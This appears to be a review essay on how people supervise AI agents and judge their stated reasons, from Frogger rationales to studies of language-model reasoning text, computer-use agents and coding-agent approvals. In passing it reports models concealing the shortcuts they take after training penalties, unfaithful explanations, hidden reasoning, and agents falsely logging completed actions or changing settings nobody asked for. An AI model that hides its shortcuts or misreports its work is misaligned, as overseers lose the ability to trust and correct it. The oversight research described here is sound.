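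In the first study, 128 people rated reasons for five moves. They rated the network's reasons higher than randomly chosen human comments, including for justifying the move and for helping people understand why the agent made it. In the second, 65 people compared the two versions. They said the complete version gave them more confidence in the agent, by 48 to 15, and preferred it for a robot that had just made a mistake, by 46 to 17.

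But human players made the moves in the videos, so the network's reasons could not have described an agent's decision process, even though they seemed to help people understand one.

With a real agent, the preferred version might have been the more misleading one. Ehsan and colleagues found that an agent can learn to play Frogger well while seeing only a limited area around the frog. A reason based on the whole board could credit such an agent with noticing a log it never saw.

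One participant thought the rationales would help catch mistakes early by revealing the agent's plans, and another wanted to use them to find and fix the faulty step in its reasoning. The rationales can't reliably support either use, because a faulty step in a rationale might come from the network that generated it and not from the agent. Ehsan and colleagues accept that people who need a deeper account may also require other kinds of explanation.

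### Correct reasons or real causes

Some philosophers would be less troubled by the Frogger result. Babic and colleagues argue that people are owed a good reason for a decision, and that nobody needs to know what went on inside the machine. They compare this to an appeals court, where a judge checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound but doesn't try to find out what really moved the trial judge, who may not know either. They also note that people have trusted paracetamol for decades although scientists still don't fully understand how it works.

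A stronger version of this view holds that a good enough justification makes transparency unnecessary. Whether a decision is correct depends on the options and on what matters to the people involved. But algorithms often rely on proxies, which are features that tend to go along with what matters, so knowing the proxy may not help anyone judge the decision.

Suppose a doctor recommends chemotherapy for a dying patient, while an algorithm recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnic group. Palliative care is better for him because chemotherapy would spoil his enjoyment of food, which is central to his life and culture, but the doctor has overlooked this. She may reject the algorithm's good advice if she learns that ethnicity influenced it, but she can see what was wrong with her own recommendation if someone reminds her what chemotherapy would do to his enjoyment of food.

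The argument fits some kinds of supervision well, such as judging RoboLeader's detours, where what mattered was whether the hazard was still there.

A justification that isn't the agent's actual reason is less useful when conditions change. In the truck example, the destroyed bridge was a good reason to go south, but the planner relied on old traffic reports and will do so again tomorrow, whether or not there is a flood. A supervisor who knows only about the bridge can't predict the next bad detour and has no reason to repair the data feed.

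On prediction, defenders of the stronger view reply that a loan applicant, for example, is better off meeting reasonable standards than studying an algorithm's quirks, because a banker makes the final decision and can overrule a bad recommendation. This assumes that the banker examines each case, but a supervisor with eight vehicles has to guess which one will go wrong before examining any of them.

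A stated reason can also hide a fault. For example, a bank's algorithm might reject a Black applicant with a credit score of 680 on the stated grounds that the minimum is 720, but approve white applicants with the same score under a lower minimum. Either minimum would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so a banker who reads one justification at a time may not notice the discrimination.

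The defenders propose auditing the justifications together, which would expose the two standards. They add that seeing race among an algorithm's inputs would not by itself prove unfairness. Such an audit is a good solution for a bank with thousands of similar decisions on file. It helps less when someone is supervising an agent whose tasks are all different, and finding an inconsistency still doesn't show what caused it.

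They also face the objection that software trained to defend decisions will defend wrong ones too. They reply that an argument for a wrong decision must contain a false claim, a gap or a bad inference, which an expert can look for. That is true, but the expert still has to find the flaw. A player in the treasure game who reads that a new path leads to more treasure has no independent way to check the amount. None of the experiments on justification described here tested whether people could tell a good justification from a bad one.

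Babic and colleagues give two examples that support looking at causes. They concede that an appeals court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe. They also imagine a transparent algorithm for allocating organs that is fair except for penalising patients who drive red sports cars. They use it to argue that understanding an algorithm doesn't guarantee trust, because understanding this one would destroy trust in it. But losing trust is the right response here, and people can lose it only if they find out about the cars. A justification that cited a patient's age and health could be entirely reasonable and still leave the penalty in place.

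They make a better case that justification helps accountability, because having to state a reason forces decision-makers to say something others can challenge. They warn that justifications can also placate people, and they doubt that machines should produce them at all, because they see weighing competing values as a human task. If they are right, a supervisor has to judge whether the agent's justification is a good one rather than simply pass it on.

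The real cause also matters for accountability because it helps show who could have prevented a bad result. If the truck takes a needless detour, the fault may lie with whoever maintains the traffic data rather than the supervisor who approved the route. Scheutz and colleagues point out that a robot can admit its errors freely because it has no reputation to protect, but the company that sells it may not want it to. They cite earlier research suggesting that people are more likely to wrongly blame other people when a robot doesn't admit its errors.

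There is little experimental evidence on this use of reasons. Winikoff cites a study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues, in which people given contrastive explanations did not understand significantly better than people given ordinary "why" explanations, but were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. Knowing what the car could have done instead, and why it didn't, may help most in deciding who is responsible for a crash.

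## Reading a language model's written reasoning

The network that produced reasons for the frog's moves had no part in choosing them, but a language model that writes out its reasoning produces both the reasons and the action, usually in that order. Suppose an agent has to book a hotel for a conference. Before it clicks on anything, it writes that the user has an early talk, so it will skip the cheaper hotel across the river. This seems to explain directly why it skipped that hotel, because it names a consideration in plain English and came before the choice. Writing out reasoning also makes models' answers more accurate.

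Written reasoning can help a language model reach an answer without explaining how it got there. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, starting each round of computation from the text so far. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the tokens carry the model's progress from one round to the next, and that this role is separate from what the words mean to an English reader. Experiments are needed to determine how much of a model's process people can work out from the English.

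### Removing one sentence at a time

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning text influenced a later one. The study used DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B, with 15 school maths problems that both models solved correctly.

To find which earlier sentences actually influenced a target sentence, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence, kept the rest and had the model write the target again. They repeated this for every earlier sentence except the one just before the target, because the model would simply have rewritten that one. They also turned off the randomness in the model's choice of words, so that only the deletion could change the result.

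Another language model rated how similar the old and new targets were on a scale up to 10. The researchers counted the deleted sentence as having influenced the target if the rating was 2 or less, counted it as having had no influence if the rating was 8 or more, and left out the cases in between. They only removed sentences and never reworded them.

Eighty native English speakers with university degrees then answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed a maths problem and the model's reasoning up to the target, with four earlier sentences marked. Participants had to pick the sentence whose removal would change the target. As a hint, they saw how the changed target would begin.

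In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the problem is how far he runs in total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four options are:

- *A*: an opening remark that James is doing sprints
- *B*: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- *C*: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- *D*: "First, let's understand the components here."

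The hint is that the changed target would begin "So first, maybe I should find". The correct answer is C, because deleting it changes how the model goes about the task. B, which contains the 60 metres, is a tempting choice, but deleting it makes no difference, probably because the model can still read the distance in the problem.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Those who spent longer on a question, had a scientific background or used AI more often did no better. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right only 40% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 42%).

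Accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek-R1's texts and 21% for Qwen-3's. The second score is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that people shared a way of reading that led them to the wrong sentences.

### What the low scores mean

The James example also shows a weakness in the deletion test. Removing one of two sufficient causes changes nothing, as with the truck that would have gone south to avoid either a jam or a toll. The problem and sentence B both supply the 60 metres, so the test counts B as having no influence. Someone who picks B has still named a possible source of the number.

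Changing a sentence in the reasoning doesn't necessarily change the solution either. In another question, the model calculates that 16 glasses cost $64, then writes "Wait, is that right?" This depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model would have gone straight on to state the total. Most participants thought the question depended on the model's earlier calculation of the discount, and few readers would guess that such an empty phrase affects whether a model checks its work. However, the phrase may have made no difference to the total.

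People did better on some questions where the influential sentence led naturally to the target. For example, most saw that "Let me calculate 25% of 16" led to the sentence dividing 16 by 4.

Turning off randomness may also have made some influences look stronger than they are. If two continuations are almost equally likely, a tiny shift in their probabilities can replace one with the other every time. In ordinary use, the model might write either one whether or not the earlier sentence is there.

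Levy and colleagues treat recognising these links as necessary for understanding the model's process from its text. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know how each sentence led to the next. For example, a supervisor who hoped to redirect an agent by editing its reasoning would have to know which sentence to edit.

Many supervisors need less than that. Someone who failed every question could still do two things the experiment did not test: say that the model was trying to find James's weekly distance, and notice if it multiplied 3 by 3 and got 6.

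### Finding a wrong step

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested whether people could find mistakes. The researchers had GPT-5 solve 27 problems in arithmetic, factual research and logic, and present each solution in six formats. They did not treat these texts as records of how the model had reached its answers.

The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in every format, then planted a single error in some of the texts. Each of the 50 participants looked for errors in six versions of one problem, some of which had a planted error. For a different problem, they rated how much they would rely on each version.

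| Format | Planted errors located | False alarms | Willingness to rely on it (1–5) | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.32 | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.04 | 22% |
| Most common answer from five attempts, with reasoning | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.37 | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.88 | 26% |
| Series of smaller questions | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.52 | 22% |
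| General template applied to the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.54 | 14% |

Plain step-by-step text did best on every measure except preference. The results suggest that adding structure to written reasoning may not help people evaluate answers, even when they like the structure. They don't mean that written reasoning itself fails to help.

At the end, participants chose the format that had made them most confident in their decisions, but they did not rate their confidence in each judgement. Sixteen chose the plan, 15 the series of smaller questions and 4 the plain steps. The formats chosen most often for confidence were not the ones in which people checked most accurately.

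However, each format received at most 50 judgements in the error task, and the false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% would be consistent with 2 mistakes in 26 and 5 in 24. The comparison with a bare answer is also awkward because a bare answer has hardly any steps in which to locate an error.

Another experiment found a similar gap between how helpful a format felt and how much it helped. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had 80 people check a model's answers to four maths problems. Two of the answers were wrong. One group read ordinary step-by-step text, and the other read self-contained steps with labels and clickable links between them. The second group rated its format as more useful and easier to use, but judged 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% for the first group, a difference that was not significant. The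 structured text was about three times as long, which may have cancelled out any benefit.

### When the reader can't check the steps

Participants in these studies could do the school maths themselves, but supervisors often have to judge work they couldn't have done. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) imitated this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* by showing high-school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult entrance-exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong. There were five groups of 25, and each group saw something different alongside the answers.

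The last column of the table gives d′, calculated here from the group averages. As with RoboLeader, d′ measures the ability to tell correct from incorrect.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
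| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who read a model's full reasoning text accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. So the text helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, but only by helping them recognise the right ones. These figures don't quite support the study's conclusion that reasoning text persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are correct.

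Readers of the full text still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, which is a problem for a supervisor whose main job is to catch errors. People who saw arguments for and against each answer accepted the fewest wrong answers. They accepted about 7 fewer per 100 than people who saw no explanation, but that difference could easily be chance.

Participants also said that 57% of the reasoning texts and 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. But a different model had written those arguments afterwards, so they could not have been a record of how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answers.

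In a small study of a narrower task, 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about whether to trust something. *LLM4Trust* (2026) reports that a model's explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%.

### Predicting a model from its stated reasons

If a model's stated reasons match what drives its answers, they should help people predict what it will answer when the question changes. Early evidence was discouraging. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites a 2023 finding that people considered models' explanations very convincing, but that how convincing the explanations were did not correlate with how well they helped people predict the model's answers.

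*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's explanations clearly helped predict its decisions, although the predictors were other language models and not people. In the study, 18 models made either-or judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained them. A predictor then guessed what the same model would decide about a similar case, once with the explanation and once without. In most of the tasks, the two cases differed in at most two details.

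The researchers measured the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

G = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Here A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is their accuracy with it. GPT-5.2's explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, which is about 35% of the gap between the original accuracy and 100%. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%.

Most of this gain came from reasons that another capable model could supply. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, and for the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. This drop was small but appeared in all five families of models, so a model's explanations do seem to contain information about its decisions that an outsider would miss. The causal graphs for StarCraft II worked like the explanations from unrelated models, by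 giving good reasons for the actions of an agent that usually had good reasons.

Explanations also reduced one kind of error: the predictors too often predicted that a small change in the case would change the answer. One predictor made this error 35% of the time without explanations and 18% of the time with them. Human supervisors may not be prone to this error, so explanations might help them less.

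For the Qwen 3 models, the researchers compared the explanation written for the user with the raw reasoning text. The explanation was about a fifth as long and consistently more useful to predictors. The model had also been instructed to name the important factors in its explanation. A supervisor who wants to predict an agent may therefore learn more from a short statement of its reasons than from its full reasoning text.

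Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked both people and language models to make predictions. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a variant, first without its explanation and then with it. For example, if GPT-4 answers that not all birds fly and mentions penguins, someone who reads this explanation can be fairly sure the model will answer yes when asked whether *some* birds fly.

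Explanations improved the predictions of both people and models. How much they helped the models depended on how the researchers had changed the question. The weaker of the two predictor models gained about twice as much as the stronger one. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer helped them no more than a justification written afterwards.

These experiments used ordinary questions, but supervisors most need explanations when an agent does something odd. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that searches for unexpected behaviour and edits the prompt to find its cause. In one case, the model Gemma 3 said in 26 of 30 attempts that a piece of code returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. When the system changed the names "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared only once in 30 attempts, so the names had caused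 the mistake.

Karvonen and colleagues built a system to look for surprising behaviour in language models. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help another AI predict which edits would change such behaviour. When the researchers ran their system on reasoning models, it found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even when the reasoning text was visible. Because the system looked for surprising behaviour, these results don't contradict the gains from reasoning text on ordinary questions. They suggest that reasoning text may help less when an agent's behaviour is most puzzling.

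### Misread reasons and missing ones

When someone draws the wrong conclusion from a model's reasoning, the error may come from the reader or from the text. The text about James's sprints did not indicate which sentences had influenced the others. Participants supplied those links themselves, perhaps by reading the text as they would a person's account of solving the problem.

In other cases, a careful reader mispredicts what the model will do because its explanation leaves out or misstates what matters. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve. Anyone who applied its stated principle would have predicted that it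 would still go straight on. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

Agreement among readers can't prove that the text is at fault, since participants in Levy's experiment often agreed on a wrong answer. In the car dilemma, the evidence is that the model broke its stated principle when it was run again.

Training can make such omissions more common. If a model is penalised for writing about shortcuts, it can avoid the penalty by taking fewer of them or by not mentioning them. In October 2026, Google reported a case in which a training penalty reduced the shortcuts a model mentioned, while those it didn't mention increased. A supervisor who judged the model by its reasoning text would have overestimated how much its behaviour had improved.

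Some models may leave little reasoning to read. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning.

Supervisors can correct a misunderstanding by reading the model's reasoning better. To recover a reason that the model never wrote down, they need evidence from outside the reasoning text, such as a rerun with the supposed cause removed, or the agent's action log and screenshots.

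## Checking the work of computer-use agents

A computer-use agent is a language model that operates a web browser, and often files and other programs too. It reads the page, takes an action such as a click or a search, and repeats this until it has finished the task. Its supervisor can check evidence of its actions, such as a screenshot or an item in a shopping cart, as well as its reasoning text.

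Microsoft researchers built Magentic-UI for this kind of supervision. Users can edit the agent's plan before it starts and take over the browser at any time, and the agent needs their approval for actions it can't undo. The trace contains the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and regular screenshots. It ends with the final answer and a summary of the process.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) used Magentic-UI to test how well people find an agent's errors. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

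### Errors that people missed

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could correct it as it worked. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or failed for technical reasons.

| Task | Wrong results | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 | An item in the log was missing from the cart |
| Save every tuna appetizer from a recipe site to a file | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll to the appetizer section |
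| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a ticket price |

In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. The participant could have found the error only by checking the cart. Someone who cited the log to justify approving this order would give a false reason, even though they had read the log correctly.

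In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

The right answer wasn't always clear. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. The researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else, so a stricter standard would have produced more failures. In the recipe task, one participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and thought five was good enough.

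### Three ways to summarise a trace

Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays for the second study:

- *Flowchart*: boxes and arrows show the agent's main actions in order.
- *Citation*: a short text gives the answer and the reasons for it, with links to screenshots.
- *Specification*: a checklist shows which requirements the answer meets, and a second list gives the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying museum membership doesn't want guest passes.

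Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged answers the agent had already produced. With each display, they saw two wrong answers and one right one. They called each answer correct or incorrect, or said they had too little information, and explained each verdict in writing. The full trace was always available.

| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
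|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 min |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 min |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 min |

The ranking is tentative. Each display had its own three tasks, so the flowchart may simply have had the hardest ones. The percentages for wrong answers are consistent with 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23, a difference of only six verdicts between the best display and the worst.

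The specification may also have helped by being incomplete, which may have led people to do extra checking. Some participants found it hard to follow without the order of events, and people opened the full trace eight times when using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation display.

### Judging an answer by its process

Six of the 12 participants accepted a wrong answer and said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done much the same.

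The aquarium task shows how a reasonable process can produce a wrong answer. The family has two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old, and plans four visits. A sensible plan is to look up the prices, add up the cost of four visits and subtract the cost of the passes. If the two-year-old gets in free, the saving is

S = 4 × (2a + c) − m

where a is the price of an adult ticket, c is the price for the five-year-old, and m is the cost of the passes.

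Suppose an adult ticket costs $40, a child's ticket $30 and the passes $300. The family saves 4 × $110 − $300 = $140. If the agent can't find the child's price and guesses $20, it reports a saving of $100, which is $40 too low even though its plan is sound and its arithmetic is correct.

A flowchart of this run could show the same boxes whether the agent had found the price or guessed it. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal a guess either. Nine of the 12 people in the third study checked calculations, probably because sums are easy to verify.

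Reviewing the process works better when the plan is faulty. In another task, the agent had to find hikes in Yellowstone that had high ratings on a travel site and recommendations from at least three people with children. It named two hikes, one of them wrong, and missed three that qualified. One participant saw that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. A summary of the process was enough to reveal this mistake because the whole step was missing.

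"The process was reasonable" is not enough to justify accepting the answer, even when it fairly describes how the agent worked, because the answer also depends on whether the agent carried out each step properly. These participants did check the agent's work, unlike the complacent convoy supervisors that Wright and colleagues described, but they looked at the wrong part of it.

The more often wrong answers come with a reasonable-looking process, the less such a process supports an answer. Suppose an agent is right half the time, and its process looks reasonable for 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process then raises the chance that the answer is right from 50% to only 54%. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not measure these rates, but five participants cited a reasonable process when they correctly trusted an answer, so people give this reason for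 right answers as well as wrong ones.

Participants also cited the evidence on the screen. One accepted a wrong answer because the display contained the information they would have used themselves. Others did not open all the screenshots.

These written reasons may not be what led people to their verdicts. Someone tired of checking might accept an answer and then write that the steps were logical. The researchers also sorted the comments into themes without counting how many wrong verdicts accompanied each reason. The comments show that people consider a reasonable process an acceptable defence of an answer, but not how many errors relying on it caused.

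### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking on a requirement or assumption scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot. The interface marked a requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent could not confirm it, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

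Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. They had about five minutes for each answer and could use the web freely.

The researchers compared the displays using Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

g = J × (M_new − M_old) / s

M_new and M_old are the averages for the two displays, and s is the pooled standard deviation, which measures the spread within each set of results. J is slightly below 1 and corrects for the fact that small samples tend to exaggerate effects. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

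When people caught an error, they took an average of 271 seconds with the original display and 230 with the new one. The spread was about 62 seconds and J was about 0.97, so g is 0.97 × (230 − 271) / 62, or about −0.65, with the negative sign showing that the time fell.

| Measure | Original display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
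| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The new display improved accuracy by two verdicts, from 35 correct out of 48 to 37. It helped people find errors faster, but the published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Both extra correct verdicts came from accepting right answers that people had rejected with the original display.

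With the new display, people were also more confident when they missed an error (4.8) than when they caught one (4.2). The green ticks may partly explain this. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand and followed the trace even where it was wrong, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent falsely claimed to have met it. One participant accepted a set of results because the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense. A checklist can evidently reassure people in the same way a reasonable process does.

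The confidence intervals show that 12 people are too few to establish much. The interval for time runs from a very large improvement to a slight slowdown. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero, and it is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats 22 missed errors as independent when they came from at most 12 people. The correction J reduces bias but can't make up for missing data.

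Many participants also did the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the differences in results between the displays. Some said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. If they don't, people at work may depend more on the display and catch fewer errors.

### Knowing what an agent did

Some agents leave changes on the user's computer that a supervisor may need to know about even if the task succeeded. In *What Did It Actually Do?*, Peng and Li (2026) interviewed 16 people about OpenClaw, an agent that can edit files and run programs, and that users can extend with abilities called skills. Twelve recognised that skills might be risky but had no concrete idea of what a skill could do.

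Peng and Li then designed AgentTrace, a display with five views of a finished task. The views show the order of the agent's actions, the files and services it touched, the permissions it used, the changes that remain, and what triggered each action. Twelve other people inspected three invented scenarios. In one, an agent that was supposed to get a programming project running also changed the computer's settings.

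| Measure | Summary and simple log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about what the agent did | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions identified (of 5) | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Score for planning a clean-up (of 4) | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Confidence in judging safety (1–7) | 3.1 | 5.4 |

Unlike the Magentic-UI checklist, AgentTrace improved performance as well as confidence. However, the questions in the AgentTrace study were easier for a display to support. A display can list the settings an agent changed, but it can list the errors in an answer only if something has already found them.

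Each person also saw every scenario with both displays, so they could remember facts from the first viewing. Peng and Li varied the order to balance this out. Participants rated their own "calibrated trust", and Peng and Li did not compare these ratings with how the agent behaved.

The questions were about what the agent had done, not why. The view that showed reasons linked each action to its trigger, such as the user's request, a skill's setup instructions or text on a web page. Some participants found this view less intuitive than the others, especially when it was hard to separate the user's wishes from the agent's own planning. But a supervisor would need to make that distinction to explain why an agent had changed a setting nobody mentioned.

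### Supervising agents on manipulative pages

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested supervision on web pages designed to trick users, for example with a pre-ticked consent box or an extra item slipped into the cart. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and, for eight others, watched a recording of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, beside a text version of its plan. They approved the agent's actions by letting the video continue, or objected by skipping it.

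Tang and colleagues write that people avoided tricks on web pages more often when supervising an agent than when working alone in 14 of 16 tasks. But their results table shows an improvement in 10, no change in 4 and a decline in 2. The largest gain was on pages with harmful default settings, where people avoided the trick 33% of the time alone and 80% when supervising. On pages that pushed visitors to register unnecessarily, people avoided the trick 40% of the time alone and 25% when supervising.

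This success was partly due to Operator, which in earlier tests without a supervisor had avoided the trick in six of the ten improved tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other four. Participants also tended to end a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This protected them from some tricks they never identified, so they made the right decision without knowing the best reason for it.

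Supervising also narrowed people's attention. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected and missed manipulative claims about the other products. Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess the agent's intentions, because the interface showed its actions but not its reasons. One assumed that the agent had bought the cheapest product and asked whether that was correct.

A supervisor who guesses at an agent's reasons can easily give it too much credit. The researchers also tested an agent based on GPT-4o, which avoided a page that used emotional pressure. In its reasoning text, the agent wrote that it was choosing the first item at a reasonable price and did not mention the pressure. A supervisor who said that the agent had recognized the manipulation would have had no evidence for it.

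### Passing tests and routine approvals

People supervising coding agents can accept the work because it passes automated tests, rather than because the process seemed reasonable. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. The instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functions.

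Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, likewise found that some developers treat test results as a guarantee of correct code. Supervisors are often right that the code passed the tests, but that is a reason to accept it only to the extent that the tests cover what matters.

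Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with agents made no clear difference. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went into the repair.

Feedback may have helped too. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects before seeing how their first three programs had really performed and 51% afterward, though practice could also explain this gain. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

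Coding agents also ask permission for individual actions, such as running a command or reading a file. These actions can do damage that never appears in the finished code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

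Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. People who use agents most may hear about more incidents and also receive more approval requests, so this difference doesn't show that knowing about the risks makes people careless.

Developers can describe sensible criteria for these decisions. In 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), developers said they consider an action's risk, its scope and whether it fits the task. But the paper also cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

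Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Users aren't necessarily wrong to approve so many requests, since most are probably harmless, and they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Still, the contrast fits the Magentic-UI results, in which people judged the plan and missed errors in the steps.

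A test with 1,053 paid testers is more informative because it had a known right answer. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most requests with an automated check. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. The experimenters recorded only whether the testers approved the command. If they had also asked the testers what the command would do, the answers would have shown whether the testers had misunderstood it or hadn't read it.

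Approval rates also don't capture other forms of supervision. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users were more likely to let the agent act without approving each step but also interrupted it more often. An interruption may be better evidence than an approval that the user had a reason, because the user has to notice something before stepping in.

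## How beliefs about an agent's abilities affect the reasons people give

People who interrupt an agent, or look back at what it did, often have to work out its reason from a few seconds of video or a line in a log. When that evidence fits several reasons, their beliefs about what the agent can do probably influence which one they give.

### From an expectation to a reason

A supervisor probably makes assumptions about what the agent can perceive and what it is trying to achieve, uses them to fill gaps in the evidence, and then gives a reason that fits the resulting account.

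Suppose an unmanned truck slows from 80 to 50 km/h on a country road while a child with a ball stands on the verge. The truck's software cuts its speed whenever the wheels slip, and they have begun to slip on wet leaves. The software can't recognise people. The supervisor can see the road, the child and the truck's speed, but not the wheel data.

A supervisor who overestimates the truck's abilities says that it saw the child and slowed down in case he ran into the road. A supervisor who underestimates them thinks the truck can't sense road conditions and only follows stored speed limits, so they say that someone must have set a limit of 50 there. Both explanations are wrong, even though they fit everything shown on the screen.

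The two supervisors will also make different mistakes. The first will trust the truck near children on a dry road, where it won't slow down. The second may tell it to speed up while the road is slippery. The first mistake is probably harder to notice, because a nearby child is a good reason to slow down. Replaying the drive without the child, and then with a dry road, would expose both mistakes.

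People readily explain machines' behaviour in terms of what the machines believe and want. In *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*, de Graaf and Malle (2019) analysed what people said about robots' behaviour to find out which mental states they attributed to the robots. The study provides direct evidence about the content of the reasons people give, but not about their accuracy.

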